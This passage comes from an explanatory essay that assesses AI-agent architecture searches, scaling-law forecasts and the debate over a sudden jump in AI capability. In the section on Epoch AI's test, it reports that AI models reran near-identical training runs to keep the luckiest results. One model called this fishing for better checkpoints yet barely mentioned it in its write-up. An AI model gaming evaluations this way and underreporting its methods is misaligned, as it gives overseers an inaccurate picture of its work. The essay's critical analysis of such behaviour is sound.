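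The number of such designs rose almost in a straight line as the experiments went on, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that more compute reliably brings more breakthroughs. But the number of designs above a fixed bar will rise this way if the chance of clearing the bar stays the same, just as the number of sixes rises with the number of dice you throw. If a design had to beat every earlier one to count as a discovery, and the 105 had appeared in random order of quality, only about five would have qualified (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/105). The best designs did keep improving during the search, but the count of 105 is little evidence of how much.

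The final comparison gives a better idea of the gain. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Design | Eight tests used during the search | Six new tests | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet (the best of the five) | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |

ASI-Arch's best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, while Mamba2, a human design, beat DeltaNet by 0.34, hence the claim that ASI-Arch achieved nearly three times Mamba2's gain. However, most of the lead came from tests that had guided the search. On the six new tests, the best design beat DeltaNet by only 0.25 points.

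Differences of this size are also unreliable. Gated DeltaNet scored 0.94 points higher than DeltaNet at the verification stage but 0.58 points lower in the final comparison. About four-fifths of that deficit came from a single test of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ.

The five finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. Every design trained on the same number of tokens, so the comparison didn't account for DeltaNet's speed. DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text in the time the finalists took.

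Most of the winning designs add gates and alternative routes to DeltaNet. FusionGatedFIRNet, for instance, combines DeltaNet's memory with paths that handle nearby and more distant text, and gives each path its own gate so that several can stay open at once. Others use a router that divides a fixed total among the paths. Some of these ideas also improved other linear designs. When the system applied its rules to three of them at 340 million weights, average accuracy rose by 2.05 points in the weakest but by only 0.35 and 0.14 points in the other two.

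Xu and colleagues asked a language model to trace where the ideas came from. It attributed 51.7% of them to the human papers, 38.2% to lessons from earlier experiments, and 10.1% to the system's own originality. Among the 105 winners, the share attributed to originality was 6.6%. These labels are rough, but they fit the finding that the winners relied on gates and convolutions and seldom used more exotic ideas, such as mechanisms borrowed from physics.

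ASI-Arch's developers contrast it with older searches that were confined to a space people had defined. It did have more freedom, because it could write new code instead of choosing from a list. But its instructions limited it to rewriting a single kind of layer. It had to keep that layer's inputs and outputs, the width and the number of heads the same, and avoid full attention. It could not change the surrounding stack of layers.

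### Sixteen agents and Context-First DeltaNet

A more recent search used a much stronger model. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues had 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra try to improve Gated DeltaNet-2, a newer version of Gated DeltaNet that controls erasing and writing separately. Each agent received a briefing of about 2,000 words on a different field, such as Bayesian filtering, streaming algorithms or computer caches. The agents kept private notes and could read a shared record of all the agents' proposals and results.

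In each round one agent proposed a design and two others reviewed it, one for its mathematics and one for its novelty. If it passed, a further agent wrote the code. To decide whose turn it was, the program calculated a score for each agent i,

A_i = r_i + c·√(log(ΣN) / N_i)

and picked the highest. Here r_i is the average reward from the agent's past rounds, N_i is the number of rounds it has had, and ΣN is the total for the team, with recent rounds counting for more in all three. The constant c sets how strongly the program favours agents that have had few turns. An agent earned a reward only if its design beat the best one the team had when the round began, so the bar rose over time, unlike ASI-Arch's.

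The team had 80 rounds and trained 63 designs with about 150 million weights each. Every design got the same amount of compute, so designs that used more compute per token trained on fewer tokens. This makes the comparison fairer than ASI-Arch's. The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, appeared in round 68.

DeltaNet predicts the value for a key k by multiplying it by the memory matrix S. Context-First DeltaNet adds a vector c that is the same for every key, so its prediction is c + Sk. In a story whose characters all live in Norway, the vector could store "Norway" once while the matrix stores each person's town. Leaving out the gates, the fading of old information and a learned shift of the keys, the update for a new key k and value v is roughly

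e = v − (c + Sk)

c → c + αe

S → S + β(1 − α)e·kᵀ

where α and β are correction strengths between 0 and 1. The vector corrects its share of the error e first, and the matrix then works on what is left. This order gives the design its name.

Several agents developed the idea over successive rounds. An agent briefed on linear attention added the vector, building on a human paper from 2026 that had added the same kind of constant term to a related method. A second agent let the model learn the point from which it measures keys, and a third, briefed on adaptive filtering, rescaled the corrections to match. The next version updated the matrix before the vector. It predicted text better but did worse on common-sense questions and retrieval. An agent briefed on predictive representations concluded from this result that the vector should correct the error first, and reversed the order.

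Natural selection would probably have discarded the version that did worse on two of the three measures. The agents could learn from it because they had a record of why someone had tried it and what went wrong. This is a small example of the foresight that Yudkowsky thought would let designers find what evolution had missed. The change was also small, since adding a constant term to a prediction is one of the first things a statistician would try.

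### Did the improvement last?

Liu and colleagues then trained the winner and its baseline with 1.3 billion weights. Lower perplexity is better.

| Test | Baseline, 150M | Context-First, 150M | Baseline, 1.3B | Context-First, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense accuracy (%) | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
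| Synthetic retrieval accuracy (%) | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |

The larger model was better on every row, so the discovery didn't only help small models. But at the larger size, the lead in WikiText perplexity fell from 3.1% to 1.9%, and the lead in retrieval fell from about 4 points to 0.4. Retrieval results also varied widely between tasks. In one task with texts of 4,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 50.4%, while in another it fell from 89.2% to 74.2%. The larger lead on common-sense questions is less secure than it looks, because BoolQ alone accounts for more than two-fifths of it. All the models used the same random seed, so we can't tell how much these scores would vary between training runs.

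The retrieval results also show how the test used in a search can mislead it. To save time during the search, the team used a quick version of the retrieval test, which gave the model the first token of the answer and then supplied the correct earlier tokens at every step. On this version Context-First DeltaNet scored 50.0% against the baseline's 28.9%, a lead of 21 points. On the full test, where the models had to write the answers themselves, the lead was only 4 points. In one task with texts of 4,000 tokens, Context-First DeltaNet scored 98% on the quick test and 1% on the full one, apparently because it could continue an answer but not start one. The baseline scored 25% and 19%.

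This matters because the quick retrieval test strongly influenced which design won. The overall score averaged the improvements in language modelling, common sense and retrieval, each divided by a fixed scale. The published scores imply that about three-quarters of the winner's total of 1.04 came from that test.

A separate search that rewarded only low perplexity found a different winner. At 150 million weights, that design had a lower perplexity on LAMBADA (46.40 against 52.33), but it was worse on WikiText, common-sense questions and the full retrieval test. There may therefore be no single best design, even among close relatives of DeltaNet, and a search guided by loss alone can miss designs that are better at particular tasks.

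Liu and colleagues also tested whether organising the agents as a team had helped. They repeated the search with one feature removed at a time.

| Version of the team | Best overall score |
|---|---|
| Full team | 1.04 |
| Agents take turns in a fixed order | 0.76 |
| Agents lose their private notes after each round | 0.56 |
| Agents have no briefings in different fields | 0.54 |

The team without briefings reached its best design in round 22 and never improved on it, which suggests that the different backgrounds helped the agents avoid getting stuck. But each team ran only one search, and one lucky idea can determine a search's best score. The scores also included the quick retrieval test, so some of the full team's advantage may come from a design that happened to suit that test.

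### AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design

Both of those searches concentrated on one type of layer. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) also let agents decide how to combine different types. In AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to assemble basic components into small models with millions of weights. The researchers then built larger versions of the best designs, with up to 3 billion weights. This produced 14 architectures, some transformers and the rest transformer-Mamba hybrids.

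At 1 billion weights, the best models of the two kinds were 2.4% and 3.8% more accurate than Meta's Llama 3.2, an ordinary transformer. *Composer* (Acun, 2026) had reported gains of up to about 2% over Llama 3.2 from an earlier search framework that also tried small models first and enlarged the best. The agents seem to have improved somewhat on that search, though both gains are modest.

Pepe and colleagues also report that their best-scaling transformer scales 54% faster than Llama 3.2 and 71% faster than Composer's best transformer. If both percentages use the same measure, Composer's transformer scales about 10% more slowly than Llama 3.2, the human design it was supposed to improve on. The agents' hybrid scales 23% faster than Nvidia's Nemotron-2 and 37% faster than Composer's best hybrid, which would again put Composer's design about 10% behind the human one. A later search may find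 similar faults in the agents' designs.

AIRA-Design gave 20 agents more freedom by asking them to write new attention mechanisms for long texts. On two tasks, matching documents and classifying text, their designs came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human results. The agents did better when they could rewrite a whole training script. Within a fixed training time, one using Claude Opus 4.5 reached a prediction error of 0.968 bits per byte, beating the best published result. But a training script includes much more than an architecture, so this result doesn't show that the agent found a better architecture.

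### Can AI systems invent something new?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more demanding test by the research group Epoch AI. The agents had to invent a way of improving a model after its initial training. This is a training method rather than an architecture, but a new family of architectures would require the same kind of invention. Epoch compared the agents' results with a recent human method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two main models had never seen the paper that introduced this method, and each had 3,000 GPU hours for experiments.

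GPT-5.6 Sol's method made training much slower. After adjusting for this, it achieved 15% of the human method's gain, down from 35%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its write-up. Any architecture search faces a version of this problem, even if every agent is honest. If the scores of 100 equally good designs typically vary by half a point because of chance, the best will look about 1.25 points better than average. Retraining the winners, as Xu and colleagues did at larger sizes, removes much of this apparent advantage if the new tests don't favour the same designs for other reasons.

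Newer models did better on Epoch's task, but they had probably seen the human paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, so its result doesn't show whether the model behind Context-First DeltaNet could have invented something comparable.

Architecture search is easier for AI systems than most research because a program can score every attempt. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents can now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but these tasks are only a narrow part of AI research. Even on these tasks, agents often succeed by refining familiar methods. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that made a program used in protein prediction more than 15% faster than the best human version. Experts called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better."

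This may be changing as models improve. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* compares AI models in a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 sped up training mostly by shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced some innovations. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from tests of public models that the abilities needed for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Conclusions about what AI systems can invent may therefore go out of date within months.

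### Has any search left the known families?

None of these searches has found a successful architecture outside the families people had already developed. Zoph and Le's controller produced convolutional networks, and the Evolved Transformer and Primer are transformers. ASI-Arch's winning designs add extra paths to DeltaNet, and Context-First DeltaNet adds a constant term to Gated DeltaNet-2. AIRA-Compose's agents produced transformers and Mamba hybrids, which engineers were already using.

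The searches were poorly suited to finding good designs unlike existing ones, so their results are only weak evidence that few exist. Nearly all of them started with a successful human design and changed a limited part of it. They also judged designs after brief training at small sizes, where an unfamiliar architecture that needed different settings would score poorly. Liu and colleagues, for example, used one learning rate and one optimizer for every candidate. This simplifies the comparison but favours designs that resemble the baseline, since those settings already suited it.

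The searches were also small. The 63 training runs behind Context-First DeltaNet used about 10^21 operations in total, less than a tenth of what it took to train a single large language model in 2023. A leading laboratory could run a search thousands of times larger and might keep the results secret, so AI systems may have found more than has been published.

Some of the rules would have excluded the transformer. ASI-Arch prohibited any design whose computation grows with the square of the text's length, which was sensible for a project on linear attention. But under that rule, a search that started from the LSTM in 2016 would have had to reject full attention, the most valuable architectural change since then.

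## Can the gain from a new architecture be predicted?

Architecture searches train small models, so their results are useful only if small models are a good guide to large ones. After training small versions of a design, researchers can forecast its loss at larger scale quite well, but they can forecast only some of its capabilities at that loss. They have almost no basis for calculating how well a design would perform if nobody has built it.

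### Coefficients and exponents

A new architecture can improve a scaling law by lowering its coefficient or by raising its exponent. If the exponent is one-sixth, lowering the coefficient by 10% gives a compute multiplier of about 1.9 at any scale.

Suppose instead that two designs have the same loss at some base amount of compute, but the new one has an exponent of 0.155 instead of 0.150. If the old design uses x times the base amount, the new one reaches the same loss with x^(0.150/0.155) times the base amount. The multiplier is therefore

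f = x^(1 − 0.150/0.155) ≈ x^0.032

| Compute, in multiples of the base | Coefficient 10% lower | Exponent 0.155 instead of 0.150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 1.25 |
| 100,000 | 1.9 | 1.45 |
| 100 million | 1.9 | 1.81 |

The better exponent would overtake the better coefficient only at about 300 million times the base compute. If training compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year, that would take 14 years.

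A design with a better exponent catches up much sooner when the gap between the exponents is larger. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gap of 0.026 between the LSTM and the transformer. With a gap that size, a design that starts with a removable loss 10% higher than its rival's catches up after a 39-fold increase in compute. With a gap of 0.005, it needs a 190-million-fold increase.

A gap of 0.005 is also hard to measure. Published tests often cover a 100-fold range of compute, and over that range the ratio of the two designs' removable losses would change by only 2.3%. Poor tuning of one design could cause much of a difference that small.

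### Are the exponents fixed?

In June 2026 Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT argued in *Neural Scaling Universality* that changes of architecture usually affect only the coefficients. They split the loss into a fixed part and three removable parts:

L = L₀ + a/τ^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ

Here τ is the amount of training, m is the width of the model (the length of its vectors), and ℓ is the number of layers. Each removable part has its own explanation:

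- **Training.** For a predictable token, the softmax function at the output has to move towards near-certainty. The corrections shrink as it gets closer, so the error falls only as the cube root of the amount of training.
- **Width.** The model has to represent more features than its vectors have dimensions. The features overlap, and their interference falls in proportion to 1/m.
- **Depth.** Most layers make similar small corrections, so extra layers mainly average out one another's errors. That part of the loss falls in proportion to 1/ℓ.

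A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has roughly N = 12m²ℓ weights. If width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3), so the part of the loss due to limited width and depth falls as N^(−1/3). The amount of training grows with the number of tokens D, so the part due to limited training falls as D^(−1/3). Compute C is about 6ND, and the best split lets N and D each grow as C^(1/2). Both parts of the removable loss therefore fall as C^(−1/6).

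Published losses from three model families (Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer) fit this idea well. When Liu and Gore let the training exponent vary, it was between 0.31 and 0.37 in four Pythia models, close to one-third. But all three families are ordinary transformers, so their losses can't show how a different architecture would perform. Liu and Gore call their idea a hypothesis that needs more testing.

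Three months later, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, reported changes that do raise the exponent. They divided a transformer into a first, middle and last section and made two main changes. One is a step at the boundaries between sections,

h → Norm(h) + αe

which rescales the running total h and adds back the first section's output e, multiplied by a number α. Without this step, the running total grows from layer to layer, and each later layer changes it by a smaller share. The other change is growth. The model starts with two copies of the middle section. After half to four-fifths of the training, the program duplicates them to make four, and all four then train separately. Most of the training therefore takes place in a shallower, cheaper model.

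Chen and colleagues tuned each design separately and trained it at budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. The table gives compute multipliers over an ordinary transformer.

| Change | At 10^18 operations | At 10^20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary step | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary step and more layers | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Boundary step, more layers and growth | 1.30 | 1.55 |

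With all three changes, the exponent rose from 0.1113 to 0.1168. Growth is a training method, since it alters the model on a schedule, and it accounts for a factor of only 1.16 at the largest budget. The boundary step is an architectural change, and its advantage also increased with scale. When the researchers made models wider but not deeper, the boundary step no longer improved the exponent, which supports their explanation that the step keeps the later layers of deep models useful.

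They then trained a grown model with 7.4 billion weights, using 1.2 × 10^21 operations. According to the fitted curves, an ordinary transformer would need 1.8 times as much compute to match it, and the advantage would reach 2.7-fold at 10^25 operations. Nobody trained the ordinary transformer at the larger budget to check. The projection to 10^25 is sensitive to small errors. If each exponent were off by 0.001, in opposite directions, the advantage could be as low as about 2.2-fold or as high as about 3.2-fold.

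Their most striking figure is a roughly 20-fold saving in compute over OpenAI's GPT-3. The grown model used about a twentieth of the compute to match the version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights on a set of 22 tests (0.387 against 0.385). By Chen and colleagues' curves, an ordinary transformer trained with their methods would need only 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as the grown model to reach GPT-3's scores. The remaining factor of roughly 5 to 8 comes from everything else that has changed since 2020, including the optimizer and the choice of training text. Switching to a more carefully filtered collection of web pages accounted for a factor of about 1.5. The GPT-3 score was also an estimate from a separate set of evaluations, and Chen and colleagues call the comparison indicative.

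The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Liu and Gore expect exponents to stay fixed only while the mechanisms behind them stay the same. One of those mechanisms is that layers do similar work, and the boundary step may change that. Liu and Gore also describe another possibility, in which each layer carries a single computation one step further and the depth part of the loss falls as 1/ℓ³. In that case, the same algebra gives an overall exponent of 3/16 instead of 1/6, and the multiplier would grow about 1.3-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, it grew about 1.1-fold.

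The improvement may also fade as models grow. Liu and Gore's formula applies to large, well-trained models, and all the exponents that Chen and colleagues measured were well below one-sixth, so their models may have been too small for the formula to apply. Gains from better optimizers have faded this way before. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) found that changing the optimizer could raise the exponent from 0.12 to 0.31 in a simple mathematical model of learning. But it also cites a study of real language models in which a newer optimizer, Muon, outperformed AdamW by about 1.4-fold in small models but only 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion weights.

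### How accurate are the forecasts?

ArchSpace, the public platform that Wang and colleagues launched in November 2026, provides a good test of such curves. Anyone who proposes a new architecture there trains it on the same data as a baseline design and publishes both failed and successful trials. The first stage uses five compute budgets: 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 times 10^18 operations. A later stage trains models with about 1 billion weights on 150 billion tokens, then on another 10 billion tokens of long texts.

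Wang and colleagues built two baselines, a hybrid that follows the design of Qwen3.5 and a model that follows the transformer Olmo 3. At each budget, they tried several model sizes, and for each size up to 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size.

The fitted curves had an average error in loss of 0.25% for the hybrid and 0.27% for the transformer. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, a small error in loss corresponds to a much larger error in compute. At 10^20 operations, the hybrid's loss is about 2.71, of which about 0.99 is removable. An error of 0.25% is therefore 0.007, or 0.7% of the removable part. The hybrid's exponent is about 0.12, and 1.007 raised to the power 1/0.12 is about 1.06, which is an error of about 6% in compute. The table applies the same conversion to runs that Wang and colleagues left out of the fit.

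| Run | Error in predicted loss | Approximate error in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, 4.4 × 10^20 operations | 0.31% too high | 8% |
| Transformer, 9.8 × 10^20 operations | 0.49% too low | 12% |
| Hybrid with 1 billion weights, 150 billion tokens (worst case) | 1.73% too high | 60% |

The last run was a harder test because it used about 130 tokens per weight, while similar models in the first stage used about 10. Developers often train small models this long because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Errors of this size could therefore matter in practice.

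Even the smaller errors can decide a comparison. The larger runs suggest that the hybrid keeps its advantage over the transformer at scale, whereas the fitted curves predict that the advantage disappears. On those curves, the transformer needs 1.24 times as much compute as the hybrid at 10^20 operations but only 1.02 times as much at 10^21, and the curves cross soon afterwards. In the larger runs, the hybrid did better than its curve predicted and the transformer did worse. Correcting for both errors raises the 1.02 to about 1.24.

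The curves probably went wrong partly because nobody can measure the irreducible loss E directly. Both designs learned from the same text, so E should be the same for both, but the fitted curves put it at about 1.72 for the hybrid and 1.49 for the transformer. Overestimating E makes the exponent look steeper than it is, and underestimating it does the opposite. Two designs can therefore appear to have different exponents because their fitted values of E differ.

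The accuracy of a prediction also depends on the form of the curve. Many studies add one term for model size and another for data. Wang and colleagues instead raised the sum of the two terms to a further power, which lets the effect of more data depend on the size of the model. This cut the error on the best runs from 0.48% to 0.13% for the hybrid and from 0.62% to 0.11% for the transformer. In an earlier study that they cite, the same change cut the error on larger, unseen models from 5.17% to 0.70%. Merrill and colleagues used the simpler form to project their hybrid's savings in data at larger sizes, so that projection is less reliable.

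### When rankings reverse

In 2022 Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten architectures, including the ordinary transformer, the Universal Transformer and a mixture of experts, at several sizes. The best design at one size was not always the best at another, so researchers who ran only a single small experiment could have chosen the wrong design for a larger model.

Sometimes a new architecture loses its lead at larger scale because the model was enlarged poorly, not because of a fault in the architecture. Chen and colleagues tested a looped transformer in which only the middle section grew while the first and last sections stayed the same size. It beat the ordinary transformer at smaller compute budgets but fell behind at the largest. When all three sections grew together, the looped transformer kept its lead.

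Tuning can mislead in the same way. When Chen and colleagues trained the design with the boundary step using the ordinary transformer's settings, it was still better, but its advantage no longer grew with scale. Wang and colleagues found that rankings can change even near the end of training. Runs with a low learning rate were ahead for most of training, but a run with a higher rate had the lowest loss after the final stage, when the rate gradually falls. They therefore compare models only after the full schedule is complete.

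Rankings can also depend on how much data is available. When the training text was not repeated, a looped model that reused one set of weights needed 6% to 16% more compute than a model with separate weights for each pass. Chen and colleagues then trained models on the same 100 million tokens, repeated ten times. The looped model was slightly worse at the two smallest compute budgets and better at the three larger ones. They think this is because overfitting depends on how many weights a model stores, and looping adds depth without adding weights. With more loops, the looped model matched the best loss of a larger, carefully tuned model while using 2.2 times less compute.

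That last result may be relevant to the gap between models and children. The dataset was about as large as BabyLM's main limit of 100 million words. A developer with trillions of tokens has little reason to share weights, but sharing them might suit a system that has to learn from only as many words as a child hears.

### From loss to ability

Researchers who have trained a design at small scale can often forecast both its loss and its average test score at larger scale. Chen and colleagues first predicted how much probability their 7.4-billion-weight model would give to the correct answers on each test, then used results from smaller models to convert this into accuracy. They predicted an overall score of 0.384, and the model scored 0.387.

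However, they based the forecast on only 17 of the 22 tests, because on the other five the small models scored too close to guessing or didn't improve steadily with training. The method therefore works best for abilities that small models already have to some degree.

Mathematical proofs can sometimes show what an architecture will be unable to do before anyone trains it. Exact recall is the simplest case. A memory of b bits can be in at most 2^b different states. If there are more possible texts than states, at least two texts must leave the memory in the same state, and the model cannot repeat both correctly. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^n texts of length n, so exact copying of arbitrary text must fail when

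n > b / log₂V

Storing an arbitrary token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so a linear attention layer with one megabyte of memory could store at most about 500,000 such tokens, however well its designers trained it.

In practice, models with fixed memory fail much earlier, because training doesn't teach them to use every bit of that memory. Samy Jelassi and colleagues proved a limit of this kind in 2024 and tested trained models. A transformer with 410 million weights was better at looking up numbers in a long phone book than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights, even though the Mamba model was far better at predicting ordinary text.

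Proofs about tracking changes, such as the order of five cups that someone keeps rearranging, favour recurrence instead. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that a certain class of shallow circuits can solve. Most complexity theorists believe that these circuits cannot track five cups through an arbitrarily long series of moves. If they are right, these transformers cannot do it either.

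This limit is less severe than it sounds. A transformer could combine the moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so ten rounds would be enough for 1,024 moves. It can also write down the order after every move and read its own notes, which removes the limit but uses more tokens. The proof establishes a weakness in the architecture, but not how often that weakness will matter to someone using the model.

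The proofs also don't give a compute multiplier. Merrill and colleagues argue from theory that greater expressive power (the ability to represent more kinds of computation) improves scaling. Their hybrid's gain over Olmo 3 is consistent with this, but they had to train models to measure how large the gain was.

Loss, in turn, can hide an important difference in ability. Suppose that one token in a thousand requires exact recall of something far back in the text. If a new design gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 on those tokens, where the old one gave 0.9, its average loss is only 0.0022 higher. The new design would be almost useless for looking things up in earlier text, yet the difference in loss is less than a third of the average error in the ArchSpace curves.

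A model can also have a lower loss and still choose the wrong word more often. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that loss doesn't measure how the correct word ranks against the others. Suppose one model gives the correct word a probability of 0.30 and a wrong word 0.35, while another gives the correct word 0.25 and every other word less. The first model has the lower loss on that word, but if each model picks its most likely word, only the second gets it right. Yue and colleagues found that a measure based on ranking also improves regularly with model size, so researchers could forecast it alongside loss.

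Performance on long texts is known to be hard to predict. Wang and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 billion weights in which performance on short texts was a poor guide to performance on long ones after further training. Their own baselines show a similar pattern. After the main training, the losses of the 1-billion-weight hybrid and transformer differed by only 2%. After training on long texts, the hybrid scored 57.0 on the long-text test RULER at 64,000 tokens, while the transformer scored 36.1. However, they had tuned only the hybrid, and the transformer used about 16% less compute, so the architecture may not explain the whole gap.

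The difference between the same two models on SciQ, a set of science questions, depended heavily on when researchers tested them. Before the final 10 billion tokens of training, the hybrid scored 28% and the other model 26%, both close to what guessing would give. Afterwards the hybrid scored 80%, and the two models were 11 points apart.

Architectures with the same loss can also be good at different things. Chen and colleagues' grown models did somewhat better than ordinary transformers with the same loss at matching brackets and on several reading tests. Chen and colleagues also cite a study in which looped models reasoned about as well as ordinary transformers of the same depth but were much worse at recalling memorised facts. A search that selects only for low perplexity, like Liu and colleagues' search, cannot take such differences into account.

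### Designs nobody has built

Liu and Gore came close to predicting an architecture's effect. They wrote that mixture of experts and looped transformers should not change the scaling law's exponents, as long as the mechanisms behind those exponents stay the same. The results so far are mixed. Chen and colleagues found that sharing weights between loops does not improve the exponent, which fits the prediction. Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, describes a mixture of experts with looped middle layers whose loss fell more steeply with compute than that of a model without loops. The two models also differed in width, number of experts and attention settings, so this result doesn't clearly refute the prediction. Liu and Gore predicted only which part of the scaling law would change, not how large the gain would be.

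Designers can do better when they know the structure of the task. Wang cites work on models of the forces between atoms. Rotating a molecule rotates the forces on it in the same way, and networks with this rule built in had better exponents. In another study, convolutional networks learned artificial languages with a strict hierarchy along a steeper curve than transformers did, because the layout of a convolutional network matches that hierarchy. In both cases, someone who knew the task could have guessed which design would do better. Nobody has such an exact description of ordinary language, or of everything else people want AI systems to do.

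Even in a toy problem, partial knowledge of how a system learns leaves a wide range of possible gains. Wang imagines a task made up of separate patterns ranked by value, and a learner that may skip some of them. In one example, the researcher knows how quickly value falls down the ranking and how quickly the learner extends its unbroken run of learned patterns from the top. The exponent could still be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.40, depending on which patterns the learner picks up beyond the first one it is missing. Wang proposes measuring such properties in real networks and using them to predict loss, but nobody has shown that this works for a large language model.

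The other evidence is the record of earlier changes. Most published improvements since 2017 have had multipliers of 2 or less, so a new refinement of the transformer probably will too. The record gives a much poorer estimate for a radically different design, because the transformer is the only recent change that seems to have brought a far larger gain, and one case is too few to estimate how often such gains occur. Published results are also biased towards successes. Wang and colleagues complain that companies seldom report which architectures they tried and abandoned. A large public record of failures would make these estimates much better.

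Testing a design takes little compute compared with using it at full scale. One training run at each of ArchSpace's five budgets takes 1.44 × 10^20 operations in total, about one seventy-thousandth of a training run of 10^25. Trying five model sizes at each budget, with 16 combinations of settings for each, would raise the total to about a thousandth of the large run. A laboratory with enough compute for the large run could therefore use the same amount to test hundreds of designs. It would still have to think of the designs, and it would probably reject any whose advantage appeared only above 10^20 operations.

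## Could a new architecture bring a sudden jump in capability?

An architecture could surprise even the people who built it if its advantage showed only in large training runs, or only on tasks that researchers seldom test. How sudden the change seemed would depend on how fast AI was already improving. Training compute is growing about 4.1-fold a year, so an architecture that used compute 10 times as efficiently would be worth about 1.6 years of growth, and one that used it 1,000 times as efficiently would be worth about five. People who expect a sudden jump usually have in mind a gain of 1,000 times or more.

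### The case for a jump

The most detailed recent case for a sudden jump is Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). "Foom" is slang for an AI going from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time. Byrnes thinks there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that large language models (LLMs) lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as one learning algorithm, repeated across the whole sheet and more or less random at the start. That design fits in a small genome, and humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to it.

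Byrnes thinks LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text. Imitation brings results quickly but stops helping near the limit of what people already know. A brain-like algorithm would be closer to AlphaZero, which learned Go without studying human games. Getting such an algorithm to human level would be very hard, but a system that reached that level by working things out for itself could probably keep improving past it with little extra effort.

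He attaches numbers to this:

- **Compute.** Training would take less than a thousandth of what GPT-4 took, or about 2 × 10^22 operations. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that in about two months at 40% of their top speed.
- **Research.** Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work.
- **Time.** That stage would last two years at most, and a single training run might cover all of it.

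The compute figure is a guess. It is a fiftieth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the computation a human brain does in 30 years, though still within his range.

Byrnes's argument only requires the new algorithm to match the brain using little compute, not to have a better architecture. The step to superintelligence then comes mostly from more neurons, faster hardware, and copies that share what they learn, which are advantages of machines in general.

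The weakest part of Byrnes's argument is his claim that LLMs will stall, which he states as a belief and does not defend. He expected them to remain research tools in the same category as search engines, and AI's results in mathematics since then count against that. He has a better answer to the objection that somebody would already have found such an algorithm. He points out that an insight can stay hidden for a long time despite a large reward, as with the Riemann hypothesis, which has gone unproved for more than a century.

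Yudkowsky bases his argument for a sudden jump on the small difference between apes and people. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, and it shaped our ancestors for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting one another. The resulting brain could also build nuclear reactors. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, he inferred that a small change to a mind's design can sometimes add many abilities at once. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but less than 10% of our effect on the world.

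### The case for gradual progress

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether a new architecture could bring a sudden jump in capability, on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson said the dispute was about how "chunky" and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. He left out the advantages of silicon and editable software because every competing team would have them.

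Hanson thought powerful architectural insights were rare. Studies of innovation find that most value comes from many small improvements, and that the few broad ones usually depend on many small ones. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so one idea that improved all of it would be extraordinary. He also thought that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, and that a system's knowledge matters more than its architecture.

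His example of the last point was Cyc, a project to enter a vast store of facts and logical rules into a computer. Cyc now looks like a poor choice. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, counts it among the predictions that are relatively easy to judge, and Yudkowsky was the one who thought it unpromising. But LLMs do depend on an enormous amount of content, which they learn from text, so Hanson was largely right about content and wrong about how a machine would get it. His view that new architectures deserve only small credit was reasonable in 2011, but it doesn't fit the transformer well.

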